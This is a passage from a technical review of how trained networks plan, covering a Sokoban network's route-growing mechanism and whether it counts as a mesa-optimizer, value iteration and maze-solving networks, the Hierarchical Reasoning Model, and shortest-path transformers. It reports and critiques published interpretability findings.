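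A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post about the same network from the research organisation FAR AI, asked whether the network could skip over a long, uneventful corridor when it plans, since a longer corridor doesn't change the strategy. It can't, because it fills in its routes square by square, and the fading makes its planning fail if the corridor is long enough.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the mechanism in detail in only one network. They are fairly confident the account holds for other DRC networks trained on Sokoban in the same way, partly because networks from several groups perform similarly and also benefit from extra computation. They acknowledge they can't prove it.

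### Comparison with the textbook algorithms

No single reference algorithm has all the parts that Taufeeque and colleagues found.

| Feature of a textbook algorithm | Counterpart in the network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional search works from both ends until the two searches meet | Segments grow from boxes and targets and join | Each route belongs to one box, not to a complete arrangement of boxes and player |
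| Value iteration spreads a number from each state to its neighbours | Activation spreads along each route | It spreads in both directions and has no discount |
| Value iteration uses the best action in each state | Directions suppress each other until one is left | The choice takes several ticks and can depend on which route connects first |
| Depth-first search goes back from a dead end to an untried turning | Negative activation travels back and revives another branch | There is no stack or record of visited states |

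Bidirectional search is the closest match. Bush and colleagues inferred it from a handful of decoded plans, and separate kernels for forward and backward growth have since been found in the weights, where they are present whatever level the network is playing. But because the network plans for each box separately, it also has to deal with conflicts between routes, and how it does this is one of the less understood parts of its planning.

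Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI research agents could independently reach the findings of a study by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote. They gave a team of agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without showing them the findings. The agents recovered on average 75.8% of the study's 11 main findings, but not the bidirectional planning. That omission isn't much evidence against bidirectional planning, because the agents were generally better at finding suitable facts to probe for than at using them to explain how the network works.

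The comparison with value iteration is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the activations of the path channels as analogous to a value function, which gives the reward the agent can expect from each state. Both spread from square to square and determine which way the agent moves. But the arrows beside the box are active from the first few ticks, before anything connects them to a target, so at that stage they can hardly be estimates of future reward.

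The activations also do not measure distance as discounted values do. With a discount of 0.97 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.83 at the start of a seven-square route and 0.69 at the start of a 13-square route, so value iteration would have chosen the shorter route in the test with two unfinished routes. The fading on large boards is better understood as a failure to maintain long plans than as a discount, although it resembles one. The activations may be closer to a measure of how strongly the network currently supports each arrow, which combines evidence from both ends of the route.

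Unlike depth-first search, the network backtracks without keeping a list of places to return to. It can construct the rejected turn at D1 again because the turn kernels keep supplying some activation there, which becomes strong as soon as the competing branch weakens.

These comparisons cover parts of the algorithm, and the whole algorithm has not passed causal scrubbing, the formal causal test. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they tried to write the algorithm as the explicit causal graph this test requires, but that this did not work well. They had no more success with three other common methods, including automated circuit discovery. Their evidence comes from interpreting some of the weights and intervening on one mechanism at a time. It strongly supports the claim that paths grow and shrink as described, but gives weaker support to the claim that these mechanisms explain most of what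 the network does on hard levels.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

*Interpreting learned search* answers this question with a clear yes. It describes the network as an agentic mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal by searching internally, and cites the network's planning process and learned value function as evidence. The group had already called the network a mesa-optimizer in *Pacing Outside the Box*, mainly because it solved more levels when given extra computation before acting. But in the full 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues had tentatively concluded that the network did not search in the strict sense.

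The network does some kind of search. Its weights show that the features it extracts are routes, and that it extends these routes, holds alternatives for the same box and drops those that fail. This largely rules out the simplest version of a commenter's suggestion on the 2024 post that the network might use the extra time to extract more complicated features from the board, as a deeper network would, without searching.

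The harder condition is the explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues require. They distinguish the mesa-objective, which guides the search, from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from the system's behaviour.

The network prefers short routes because of the speed at which its kernels fill in squares. Training penalised every step by 0.1, so an observer would conclude that the network tries to save steps, but Taufeeque and colleagues find no such penalty in the path channels. Saving steps is therefore part of the behavioural objective only. They treat this as a case of a learned goal that differs harmlessly from the training reward. It could equally mean that the network has no explicit score for plans, and that good plans win because of how plans grow.

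*Selection vs Control*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world and calculates its course by formula. The missile has an objective and reasons about how to achieve it, but it doesn't choose among candidate plans, so it would lack a goal in the mesa-optimizer sense. The Sokoban network does more, since it can hold two routes and eliminate one. But it chooses between directions on individual squares, and nothing in the published account shows it scoring one complete plan for all four boxes against another.

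The group's conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues), make a weaker claim about the value function than the 2025 paper does. They define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion, and describe the network as having only "sort of a value function". They still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

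Even on a generous reading, the network can pursue only a narrow range of goals. The post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* expresses the same reservation about the maze network that began this line of research, calling it "technically a learned optimizer" but one too limited to reveal much about more capable systems. The Sokoban network is a richer example, since it has to handle boxes that block each other and mistakes it can't undo, but its targets are still squares of one colour.

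The case for a mesa-optimizer would be stronger if researchers could change the network's goal without changing its search. They could test this by writing a false target into the eight channels that mostly mark targets. If the network then formed new routes to that square and pushed boxes there, the goal would be a separate part that the search takes as input. If the routes didn't change, or if researchers had to change them by rewriting the arrows directly, the goal would seem to be spread through the planning rules.

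Any verdict is provisional because 21 channels remain unlabelled. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that some of them hold heuristics for harder levels. They also can't explain why routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in all directions when a box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart, but not when they are farther apart. If the network relies heavily on these heuristics to choose a plan, the part of it that most resembles an objective may be among the unlabelled channels.

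Taufeeque and colleagues hope that similar work could find and correct the goals of language-model agents, if these agents search internally. That would be a large step. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) points out that such studies examine networks trained for planning and do not locate a planning circuit inside a pretrained language model.

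## Value propagation in maze-solving networks

Researchers had to examine the weights of a Sokoban network to learn how its plans spread from square to square. In a value iteration network, the designers build in this spreading, and training determines only what spreads. The design suits mazes because one number per square is enough to find a path to the goal from any square.

### Value iteration built from convolutions

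Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, pointed out that a round of value iteration on a grid amounts to a convolution followed by a maximum. Their network works as follows:

1. A small convolutional network turns the picture of the maze into a reward map, with a number for every square.
2. A convolution computes a value for every action on every square. With textbook weights, the channel for "right" would add the reward of the square to the right and that square's discounted value.
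3. The maximum over these channels becomes the square's new value.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the same weights. The number of rounds grows with the size of the grid, so that value can travel from the goal to every square.
5. A final layer reads the action values at the player's square and chooses a move.

In an example three-by-three grid, the goal is in the top right corner and a wall is in the middle. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, entering the wall gives −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. All values start at 0, and squares beyond the edge count as 0.

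```
Maze          After round 1      After round 2
.  .  G       0    1    0        0.9  1    0.9
.  #  .       0    0    1        0    0.9  1
.  .  .       0    0    0        0    0    0.9
```

In the first round, the two squares beside the goal get the value 1. In the second, the top left and bottom right squares get 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, the middle left square gets 0.81, because moving up is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and moving through the wall is worth −1 + 0.81 = −0.19.

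A textbook table would not contain the 0.9 on the goal or the wall. The convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so it treats both as ordinary squares that the player can leave. In the third round, the squares beside the goal rise to 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, as if the player could step out of the goal and collect the reward a second time. Their true value is 1, but the best move from each square is still correct.

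*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) also notes that the design allows every action in every state, including moves into walls. Tamar and colleagues found that their networks compensated by giving obstacles very low rewards.

On 28-by-28 grids with random obstacles, the value iteration network reached the goal in 97% of new grids, compared with 74.2% and 76.6% for two convolutional networks without the loop. On 8-by-8 grids, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time. Repeating the same computation in every round evidently helps, especially when training examples are scarce. When each round had its own weights, and so could learn a different computation, the success rate on 16-by-16 grids fell from 99.3% to 95.6%, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of the training data.

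### Are the learned values the true ones?

Tamar and colleagues plotted the reward and value maps for a sample grid. The reward was very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The value was highest at the goal and decreased along routes leading away from it around the obstacles. They concluded that the network had learned a useful planning computation, which the plot supports. But they did not compare the value map with exact values, and the small grid shows that values can increase towards the goal and still be wrong.

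The design does not require the network to compute the true values for the real task. The network solves its own planning problem, with learned rewards and moves, and Tamar and colleagues assume only that the best plan for this problem is useful in the real task. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018) states that value iteration converges to the optimal values from any starting values but needs a model of the environment. Because the network learns its model, its values may converge to the solution of a different problem.

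A network's behaviour can reveal some errors in its values. In an experiment in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021), a value iteration network often got trapped in a local optimum of its value function and stopped moving. Exact values can't cause this in a maze where only the goal gives a reward, because every square connected to the goal has a move that leads closer to the goal.

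Another option is to train a network directly on exact values. An early paper, *Neural network design for J function approximation in dynamic programming*, trained a recurrent network to output the remaining cost from every clear square. A close match to the exact values would show that a recurrent network can represent them, but not that it computes them when trained only to find the path. The paper left tests on new mazes for later work.

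### Deep thinking networks

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, kept the repetition but removed the built-in planning, so their network has no reward map and no maximum over actions. It repeatedly applies the same block of four convolutional layers to a picture of a maze, then marks each pixel as on or off the path. They trained it on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 pixels and tested it on 13 by 13 mazes. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70% when run for five extra iterations.

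The network can produce an output after every iteration, so its progress is visible. In one example, the output after four iterations showed two routes leaving the start. The wrong one then faded, and after seven iterations only the correct path remained. By the ninth, a few pixels had flipped to the wrong answer.

*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of deterioration overthinking and makes two changes to prevent it. The first, called recall, gives the network the picture of the maze again at every iteration. The second trains the network to improve half-finished solutions without knowing how many iterations have passed. Still trained only on 9-by-9 mazes, these networks solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes on average and 74% of 201-by-201 mazes, as well as an 801-by-801 maze in 20,000 iterations. Without the second change, they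 solved 83% of the 59-by-59 mazes, and without recall they failed.

This is strong evidence for a procedure that works at any size, but several procedures would fit. Bansal and colleagues narrowed the choice somewhat with interventions. They ran a network on one maze for 50 iterations, then replaced its activations with those from a different maze. The network recovered and solved the maze in its input picture. It also recovered after they set all the activations to zero, and after they moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start. Value iteration would pass these tests, since it converges from any starting values.

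### Filling dead ends

The post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a retrained network of this type and its output over 40 iterations on a 33-by-33 maze. The network ruled out blind alleys throughout the maze, working from their tips inward. This method is known as dead-end filling. It closes every open square that has only one open neighbour, unless that square is the start or the goal, and repeats until no such square is left. The training mazes have no loops, so only one route connects the start and the goal, and that route remains.

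The example graph becomes such a maze if the player can move both ways along each edge.

```
S – A – B – C – G
|
D – E – F
```

| Procedure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search from S reaches | A, D | B, E | C, F |
| Value spreading from G reaches | C | B | A |
| Dead-end filling closes | F | E | D |

After three rounds, dead-end filling has left only the path, and value iteration can choose A over D. In a long winding corridor with short side alleys, filling would finish after a few rounds, while value iteration would need more because value would have to travel the length of the corridor.

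According to the post, the network marks the start and goal as positive and the dead ends as negative, then spreads both marks through the maze. Once marks have reached a junction from all but one of its branches, the junction becomes negative if all those marks are negative, and positive otherwise. The evidence is a series of pictures of one maze, without any interventions.

Bansal and colleagues' swap experiment suggests that networks of this type use a more flexible method than textbook filling, which never reopens a closed square. If the activations from the second maze marked part of the first maze's path as closed, textbook filling would leave the path broken. A network that recovers must be able to reopen squares, possibly by repeatedly computing, from the walls in the picture, which directions lead to the start or the goal.

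### Loops and open starting points

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested the dead-end-filling hypothesis on mazes with loops, where it predicts mistakes. Dead-end filling leaves loops in its answer because no square on a loop is a dead end, whereas breadth-first search and value iteration would still find a shortest path.

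DT-Net, a pretrained network from Bansal and colleagues, solved every test maze without loops up to 99 by 99 pixels when given 3,000 iterations. Its accuracy fell quickly once the mazes had loops, which remained in its output, and more iterations didn't help. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong. These shared mistakes are much better evidence that the network uses dead-end filling than the shared correct answers are, because they rule out algorithms that would have solved those mazes.

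DT-Net stops matching dead-end filling when the start of the maze has more than one open neighbour. In the training mazes, the start always had one. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more, DT-Net's accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes without loops fell from 100% to 72%, and it fell further with each additional neighbour. Dead-end filling would have solved all of these mazes. Some of the network's answers were one or two pixels off and others lacked large parts of the path, and the researchers found no pattern in the failures. The small maze above also has a start with more than one open neighbour, since S is next to both A and D.

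A second pretrained network, PI-Net, produced similar outputs with some segments missing, so it rarely matched dead-end filling exactly. It performed better with open starting points, at 94%.

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on mazes with loops. Even a small proportion of loops in the training data greatly improved overall accuracy, but the networks became worse at solving larger mazes. The networks' outputs no longer resembled any algorithm the researchers could identify, so more varied training did not turn dead-end filling into breadth-first search or value iteration.

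The study also complicates the claim by Bansal and colleagues that their networks settle into a fixed state. On 59-by-59 mazes, DT-Net's activations ended up alternating between two points in 98 of 100 cases and between two loops in the other two, whereas textbook value iteration would converge and dead-end filling would stop. The alternation doesn't affect the answer, because the output layer gives the correct path in all these states, but it shows that the network can match an algorithm's outputs without matching all of its computation. Knutson and colleagues therefore call their result emulation. Comparing the network's intermediate states with the algorithm's would be a stronger test, and they cite some evidence from earlier work that these match.

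### Maps and goals inside other maze networks

Maze-solving transformers receive the maze in a harder form, as a list of connections between squares. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, found that a linear probe could reconstruct the entire maze from the hidden state at a single position. The vectors for the names of squares also reflected the squares' locations. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) continued this work on mazes of up to 7 by 7 squares and found causal evidence that the models use such an internal map. According to the summary of this research in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), some attention heads also follow the maze's connections.

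These findings concern the map of the maze, which a network would need for any search algorithm but could also use to follow a rule of thumb. They don't include a frontier, a table of values or any other intermediate result of a search. The attention heads are the most suggestive evidence of search, because most search algorithms include a step that looks up a square's neighbours. To show that a model searches, researchers would have to find such lookups chained together, as Brinkmann and colleagues did for trees.

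*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) looks for the goal inside a network that moves an agent through mazes containing a piece of cheese. Depending on the maze, the agent heads for the cheese or for the top right corner. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the location of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activations of these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's behaviour changed. The network's representation of the goal's location is therefore partly separate from the rest of the computation, which would be important evidence for a learned optimizer.

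The network could use the cheese's location to choose a move in different ways. If it ran value iteration, it would start from the cheese and produce activations that fall with walking distance to the cheese. A simpler network might store only the direction of the cheese and follow whichever corridor points that way. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking squares that are close to the cheese in a straight line but separated from it by a long wall, where value iteration would produce low activations.

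### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a recurrent transformer with 27 million parameters. A low-level module updates its state several times for each update of a high-level module, and the network produces its answer from the high-level state. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced the network and tested it on tasks including 30-by-30 mazes whose shortest path is longer than 110 steps. The network was trained on 1,000 examples, and an answer counted as correct only if it was a shortest path.

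The paper includes pictures of the paths the network would output at intermediate stages. In mazes, it "appears to initially explore several potential paths simultaneously", then drops blocked or inefficient routes and refines the rest. In Sudoku, the changes reminded the researchers of depth-first search. They say a definitive account of the algorithm is beyond the paper's scope. An early picture with several routes is weak evidence of exploration, because the network makes a separate prediction for every square. If its predictions don't clearly favor one of two routes, squares from both may appear in the picture, whatever method the network uses.

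Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, measured how quickly the network finds a valid path. The share of mazes with a valid path was 24.7% after the first of 16 steps and 88.7% after the second, and then levelled off near 93%. This is too fast for a search that advances one square per layer. Each step runs the two four-layer modules a total of six times, so two steps apply 48 layers. Such a search would therefore cover 48 squares from one end or 96 from both, but the paths are longer than 110 squares. Attention can move information much further in one layer, so the network may join distant pieces of a route, or it may guess much of the route from local features and then repair it.

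Interventions show that both states matter:

- Setting the high-level state to zero at every step lowered the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points. Doing the same to the low-level state lowered it by 8.5.
- Replacing the low-level state with that of another maze lowered the share by 43 to 56 points from the fifth step onward. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step, when the share fell by 26 points.

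Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the low-level state carries the unfinished path. The network apparently recovers less well from a wrong low-level state than from a missing one. By contrast, the networks of Bansal and colleagues recovered when given the activations from another maze.

Their probes provide less evidence about how the network finds its path. A probe on the final high-level state classified the path as valid or invalid with 95.7% accuracy, and one on the low-level state did so with 92.1%. But about 93% of the paths are valid at that stage, so unless the test set was balanced, always predicting "valid" would be about as accurate. Removing the directions found by the probes had no more effect than removing random ones. A test for value iteration would need to decode each square's distance from the goal, then change that distance inside the network and check whether the route changes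 as predicted.

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested how far information spreads. They added noise to the high-level state at one square on the path and measured what share of the resulting change stayed within one square of it along the path. The share was 37% in HRM and 58% in a smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. Changes are therefore concentrated near their source, and repeated updates can carry them further. This is consistent with the network building the path from local pieces. It doesn't favour any particular search algorithm, because the measure doesn't show whether information normally flows from the goal, from the start or out of dead ends.

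Other researchers doubt that HRM reasons its way to a solution. Rodrigues and Kang cite a 2026 analysis by Ren and Liu that describes the model as a structured guesser, partly because its state sometimes changes after it reaches a solution.

### When spreading looks the same

When a maze has one goal and all steps are equal, value iteration and a breadth-first search from the goal reach the squares in the same order. Even clear evidence that activation spreads out from the goal would therefore be consistent with both algorithms.

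Breadth-first search and value iteration can favour different routes when steps have unequal costs. For example, a short route through a muddy square can have a higher total cost than a longer, dry one. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017) describes value iteration as a generalisation of Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the lowest-cost route in such cases.

```
S → M → G
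S → P → Q → R → G
```

Entering G gives a reward of 1, entering M gives a reward of −0.5, and the discount is again 0.9. Breadth-first search from the goal reaches S through M in the second round and stops there. Value iteration also gives S a value through M in the second round, −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, but in the fourth round it replaces this with 0.729, the value of the dry route. This revision of a square that was already reached is the sign of value iteration. Mazes with several goals of different worth can also produce such revisions.

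The pattern also depends on the rewards the network has learned. Suppose every move gives a reward of −1, there are no other rewards and no discount, and all values start at 0. Each square's value then falls by 1 per round until the number of rounds equals its distance from the goal, so the region where values have stopped changing spreads outward from the goal. Tamar and colleagues' networks learned a small penalty for ordinary squares, so a researcher who looked only for a growing bright area could miss value iteration in a network that was running it.

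## Learned procedures that match no textbook algorithm

Knutson and colleagues could match DT-Net with dead-end filling because they already had that algorithm in mind. When no known algorithm fits, researchers can examine what a network's activations contain, write a new algorithm from what they find, and run it without the network. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spectral Journey* for small transformers that find shortest paths, and arrived at an algorithm they believe is new.

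### Shortest paths in two layers

The graphs in this study have 3 to 10 nodes, with a path between every pair of nodes and edges that run both ways. There are about 12 million such graphs. Cohen and colleagues trained the network on about a million problems and tested it on about 500,000, using only graphs that were not in the training data for the test. The input lists the edges in random order with a marker after each one, then the nodes, the start and the target. The network outputs the path one node at a time.

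Networks with one layer failed, but two layers were enough whether the network had one, two, four or eight attention heads. The reported accuracy is 99.42%. The hardest problems were usually those with many routes only slightly longer than the shortest one.

A path between ten nodes can be nine steps long, so a two-layer network can't find the first move of such a path by advancing a frontier one step per layer. The order of learning is also evidence against a growing frontier, because the network first learned single-edge paths and then improved on all longer paths together. Cohen and colleagues found no evidence of the traditional methods. Depth alone doesn't rule out every such method, however, because the simplified transformers of Ye and colleagues triple their reach with each layer and so cover exactly nine steps in two layers.

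In the second layer, one type of head attends to the markers of edges that touch the current node, and another to the markers of edges that touch the target. In the four-head network, the first type gave edges touching the current node an average normalised attention of 0.75, and other edges 0.03. The second type gave edges touching the target 0.87, and other edges 0.04. The researchers identified these heads by inspecting attention maps for paths of at least four nodes. The pattern was weaker on shorter paths, where they suggest the network may simply look up an edge that joins the start to the target.

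The network therefore seems to compare edges near its current position with edges near the target. The information it compares depends on what the first layer has stored at the markers.

### A map of the edges

Cohen and colleagues compared the stored information with a standard construction from graph theory. The construction begins with the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. The original graph could be, for example, the earlier one with two-way edges and an extra dead end, H.

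```
F – E – D – S – A – B – C – G
            |
            H
```

The edges D–S, S–A and S–H all meet at S, so they form a triangle in the line graph. The remaining edges form two chains leading away from this triangle.

The normalised Laplacian is a table that describes the line graph. It has 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) where edges i and j are neighbours, and 0 elsewhere, with dᵢ for the number of neighbours of edge i. An eigenvector of this table is a list u, with one number per edge, that the table only rescales when it multiplies the list. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue λ. If the squares of the numbers add up to 1, then

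λ = Σ over neighbouring edges i and j of (uᵢ/√dᵢ − uⱼ/√dⱼ)²

A small eigenvalue therefore means that neighbouring edges have similar numbers, after adjusting for how many neighbours each has. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector depends only on the numbers of neighbours. The eigenvector for the next smallest eigenvalue is the Fiedler vector, which spreads the edges along a line as smoothly as possible. The first k eigenvectors after the eigenvector for 0 give each edge k coordinates, called its spectral embedding. For the graph above, the first two coordinates are as follows.

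| Edge | F–E | E–D | D–S | S–H | S–A | A–B | B–C | C–G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiedler vector | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.31 | −0.56 | −0.46 |
| Next eigenvector | −0.52 | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 | −0.24 | −0.27 |

To compare this map with the network, Cohen and colleagues ran each graph through the network 100 times with different node names and edge orders. They reduced the activations at the edge markers to the few directions in which they varied most, measured the distance between every pair of edges, and averaged over the 100 runs. The best cosine similarity between these distances and those in the spectral embedding was 0.93, 0.91 and 0.91 for the networks with one, two and four heads, all with four directions and four eigenvectors. With eight heads it was 0.83. The ordinary correlation for the four-head network was 0.92.

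These high correlations are for activations averaged over many orderings of the edge list. Each marker can read only the edges listed before it, so a single run can't contain the complete map. Averaging fills the gaps, but the network has to find its path from a single run. Cohen and colleagues also don't report comparing this map with others. Any sensible map places neighbouring edges close together, so the number of steps between edges might have correlated with the activations almost as well.

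### Spectral Line Navigation

From the map and the two attention patterns, Cohen and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation (SLN). It computes the spectral embedding of the edges and then, starting at the start node, repeats three steps until it reaches the target:

1. Collect the edges that touch the current node and the edges that touch the target.
2. Measure the distance in the embedding between every edge in one group and every edge in the other.
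3. Find the closest pair, and cross the edge of that pair that touches the current node.

Suppose the start is S, the target is G and the embedding uses only the Fiedler vector. The only edge at G is C–G, whose coordinate is −0.46. Of the edges at S, S–A is closest to C–G, at a distance of 0.49, compared with 0.61 for S–H and 0.74 for D–S, so SLN moves to A. It then moves to B, because A–B is only 0.15 from C–G. At B, the edge to C is slightly closer than the edge back to A, 0.10 against 0.15, so SLN moves to C and then reaches G.

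SLN can also fail on this graph. From E to S, the right move is to D. But F–E, at 0.34, is closer to D–S than E–D is, so SLN moves back and forth between E and the dead end at F forever. F–E is an end edge with only one neighbour, and normalising has shrunk its number. Adding the second eigenvector corrects the mistake by making the distance about 0.71 through F and 0.66 through D. More eigenvectors don't always help, though. If H is removed, SLN moves correctly from S to A on the way to G with one eigenvector, but wrongly to D with two.

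SLN found the shortest path in 99.32% of test problems, almost as often as the network, but this result depends on how k was chosen. The Fiedler vector was enough for roughly 80% of graphs. For the others, Cohen and colleagues increased k, apparently until the algorithm succeeded. They give no rule for choosing k without already knowing the answer, which the network isn't given.

They also used the algorithm to predict how wide the network must be. A ten-node graph has up to 45 edges, so the Laplacian of its line graph can be as large as 45 by 45, and they argued that the network's hidden state must be wider than 45 to represent it. Networks of width 64 and above learned the task, but a network of width 32 did not. Width 32 was enough when graphs had at most 15 or 25 edges, but not when they had up to 35.

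A prediction of where a network will fail is stronger evidence than a good fit found afterwards, but this prediction would follow from any method that gives each edge its own direction in the hidden state. It also seems somewhat at odds with an algorithm that usually needs only one eigenvector, and with activations that matched four eigenvectors.

### What a re-implementation proves

If an extracted algorithm solves the task by itself, then the information the researchers identified is enough to solve it, and their account of the attention heads has not left out anything essential to doing so. This is much weaker evidence that the network solves the task in the same way. Breadth-first search would score 100% on the same test, within 0.6 percentage points of the network, but that would not show that the network runs breadth-first search.

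Agreement on errors would be more informative. On 500,000 problems, the network made about 2,900 mistakes and SLN about 3,400. These could be on nearly the same problems or entirely different ones. If the errors were independent, about 20 problems would be in both sets. Some additional overlap would be likely anyway, because some problems are hard for many methods, so the comparison should also check whether the wrong moves match. Knutson and colleagues made this kind of comparison for DT-Net, but Cohen and colleagues did not report one.

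They also did not report any intervention on the activations. On the graph above, a researcher could swap the map coordinates of edges D–S and S–A after the first layer without changing the node names. With G as the target, SLN would then move from S to D, and a network that navigates by these coordinates should do the same. With E as the target, the swap should push the network towards A instead. Removing the coordinates should also harm performance more than removing random directions of the same size. If the network passed all these tests on graphs where spectral distance and step distance disagree, that would largely settle whether it navigates by these coordinates.

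Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, came closer to testing agreement. Their transformers learn paths through a single graph of 200 nodes. The prompt names only a goal and a start, so the network must store the graph in its weights. For the analysis they used one layer with one attention head, which attended mainly to the goal and the current node. They reduced its computation to a score for every possible next node:

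score(next) = e(next) · [v(goal) + v(current)]

Here e is the network's learned vector for a node's name, v is the vector the attention head passes on for a node, and the dot is the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The algorithm moves to the highest-scoring node and repeats.

On 500 new pairs of nodes, the reduced algorithm was right 99.8% of the time and the full network 99.6%. Most pairs have several valid routes, so both methods can be right while choosing different paths. The researchers report that "over 75%" of the paths were identical on 2,000 pairs, so up to a quarter may have differed despite the similar accuracy.

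Unlike SLN, which computes its map without the network, the reduced algorithm uses the trained network's own vectors and leaves out the rest of the network, so it works like a large ablation. It is therefore better evidence that the omitted parts matter little, but SLN is a harder test of whether researchers know what the map contains.

Khona and colleagues found that the inner product between the embeddings of the goal and a possible next node fell as the average path between them grew longer. Moving to the neighbour with the highest inner product therefore tends to shorten the remaining route, which would explain why the network preferred short paths even though its training paths were chosen at random. About 20 numbers per node were enough for a graph of 200 nodes, so a useful embedding can have far fewer dimensions than the graph has nodes.

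### Answers stored in the weights

A network that has learned one fixed graph may not need distances. In *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a transformer also learns from written paths and must complete new ones given a start and a target. The paper begins with a handwritten rule that chooses any node that is one edge from the current node and can reach the target. In their theory of graph search, Ma and Sojoudi likewise distinguish between testing whether a child reaches the goal and choosing the child closest to it.

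In a simplified one-layer network whose attention is fixed on the target, the score of each next node is

score(next) = M[current, next] + V[target, next]

where M and V are tables of weights. Wang and colleagues proved that training tends to raise the entries of M for edges in the training paths. It tends to raise an entry of V if some training path to that target passes through or ends at that node. In ordinary one-layer networks trained on 100-node graphs, almost all the attention did go to the target, and the weights contained both tables.

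The table of reachable nodes was incomplete. Suppose the training data for the original one-way example graph contain every edge and the path A → B → C → G, but no path that passes through A on the way to G. The network learns that B and C lead to G, but not that A does, because A occurs only as the starting point of paths to G. At S, with G as the target, V therefore gives neither A nor D a high score. Breadth-first search or backward chaining would join S → A to the rest of the path.

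Wang and colleagues sorted test pairs by how many such links were missing. For a pair of degree 0, the table records that the start leads to the target. For degree 1, it records this only for one of the start's neighbours, and higher degrees need further joins. The example from S to G has degree 2. Accuracy dropped sharply from degree 2 onward, even with up to six layers and six heads. The weights for pairs that were connected but never observed were almost the same as those for unconnected pairs.

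In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) repeated the test and tried to fill the gaps by training the network to predict several nodes ahead.

| Training | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next node only | 92.6% | 86.6% | 63.8% | 30.8% |
| Three nodes ahead, with added layers and hints | 93.6% | 89.7% | 72.8% | 45.2% |

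In a simplified version, the researchers supplied the correct edges to the extra prediction step. Observed connections had an average weight of 0.63, unobserved connections that this training can add, according to the theory, averaged 0.34, and the rest were near zero. Predicting further ahead thus helps the network store more connections during training, but these weights don't show that the network joins them when it answers.

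Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect from reinforcement learning in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They assume that the network chooses the next node based only on the current node and the target, and the attention patterns in their experiments support this. Under that assumption, the best ordinary training can do is reproduce how often each next node followed each pair of current node and target in the data. For a pair that never occurred, any answer fits equally well. Reinforcement learning does better mainly because the network explores and generates new correct paths to learn from.

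A stored map can reach much further than these incomplete tables. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had networks memorise star graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Given the tip of an arm, the network had to name the arm's first node, which would take up to ten steps to find by tracing the arm back. For this task, the researchers trained the network only on the final answer, using 75% of the arms. Accuracy on the other arms was as high as 100%.

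This is possible because the tip and the first node of an arm had similar vectors. The network could solve the ten-step problem with a single comparison, by picking the neighbour of the centre whose vector was most similar to the tip's. The same arrangement appeared in networks that had memorised only the edges, without any path-finding examples. Networks whose vectors were frozen at random values could not learn the task. These results suggest that training arranges the vectors so that the network later needs little or no step-by-step search.

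It is still unclear why some networks learn such a map while others learn the incomplete tables. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the networks in *ALPINE* did worse because they saw only paths, whereas their own networks and Khona and colleagues' also memorised single edges. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhong and colleagues included every edge in their training data as a two-node path and accuracy still fell at degree 2. The two sets of results may also conflict less than they seem to, because Khona and colleagues trained on all the paths between a fifth of the connected pairs and did not sort their test pairs by degree, so many of the test pairs may have been easy.

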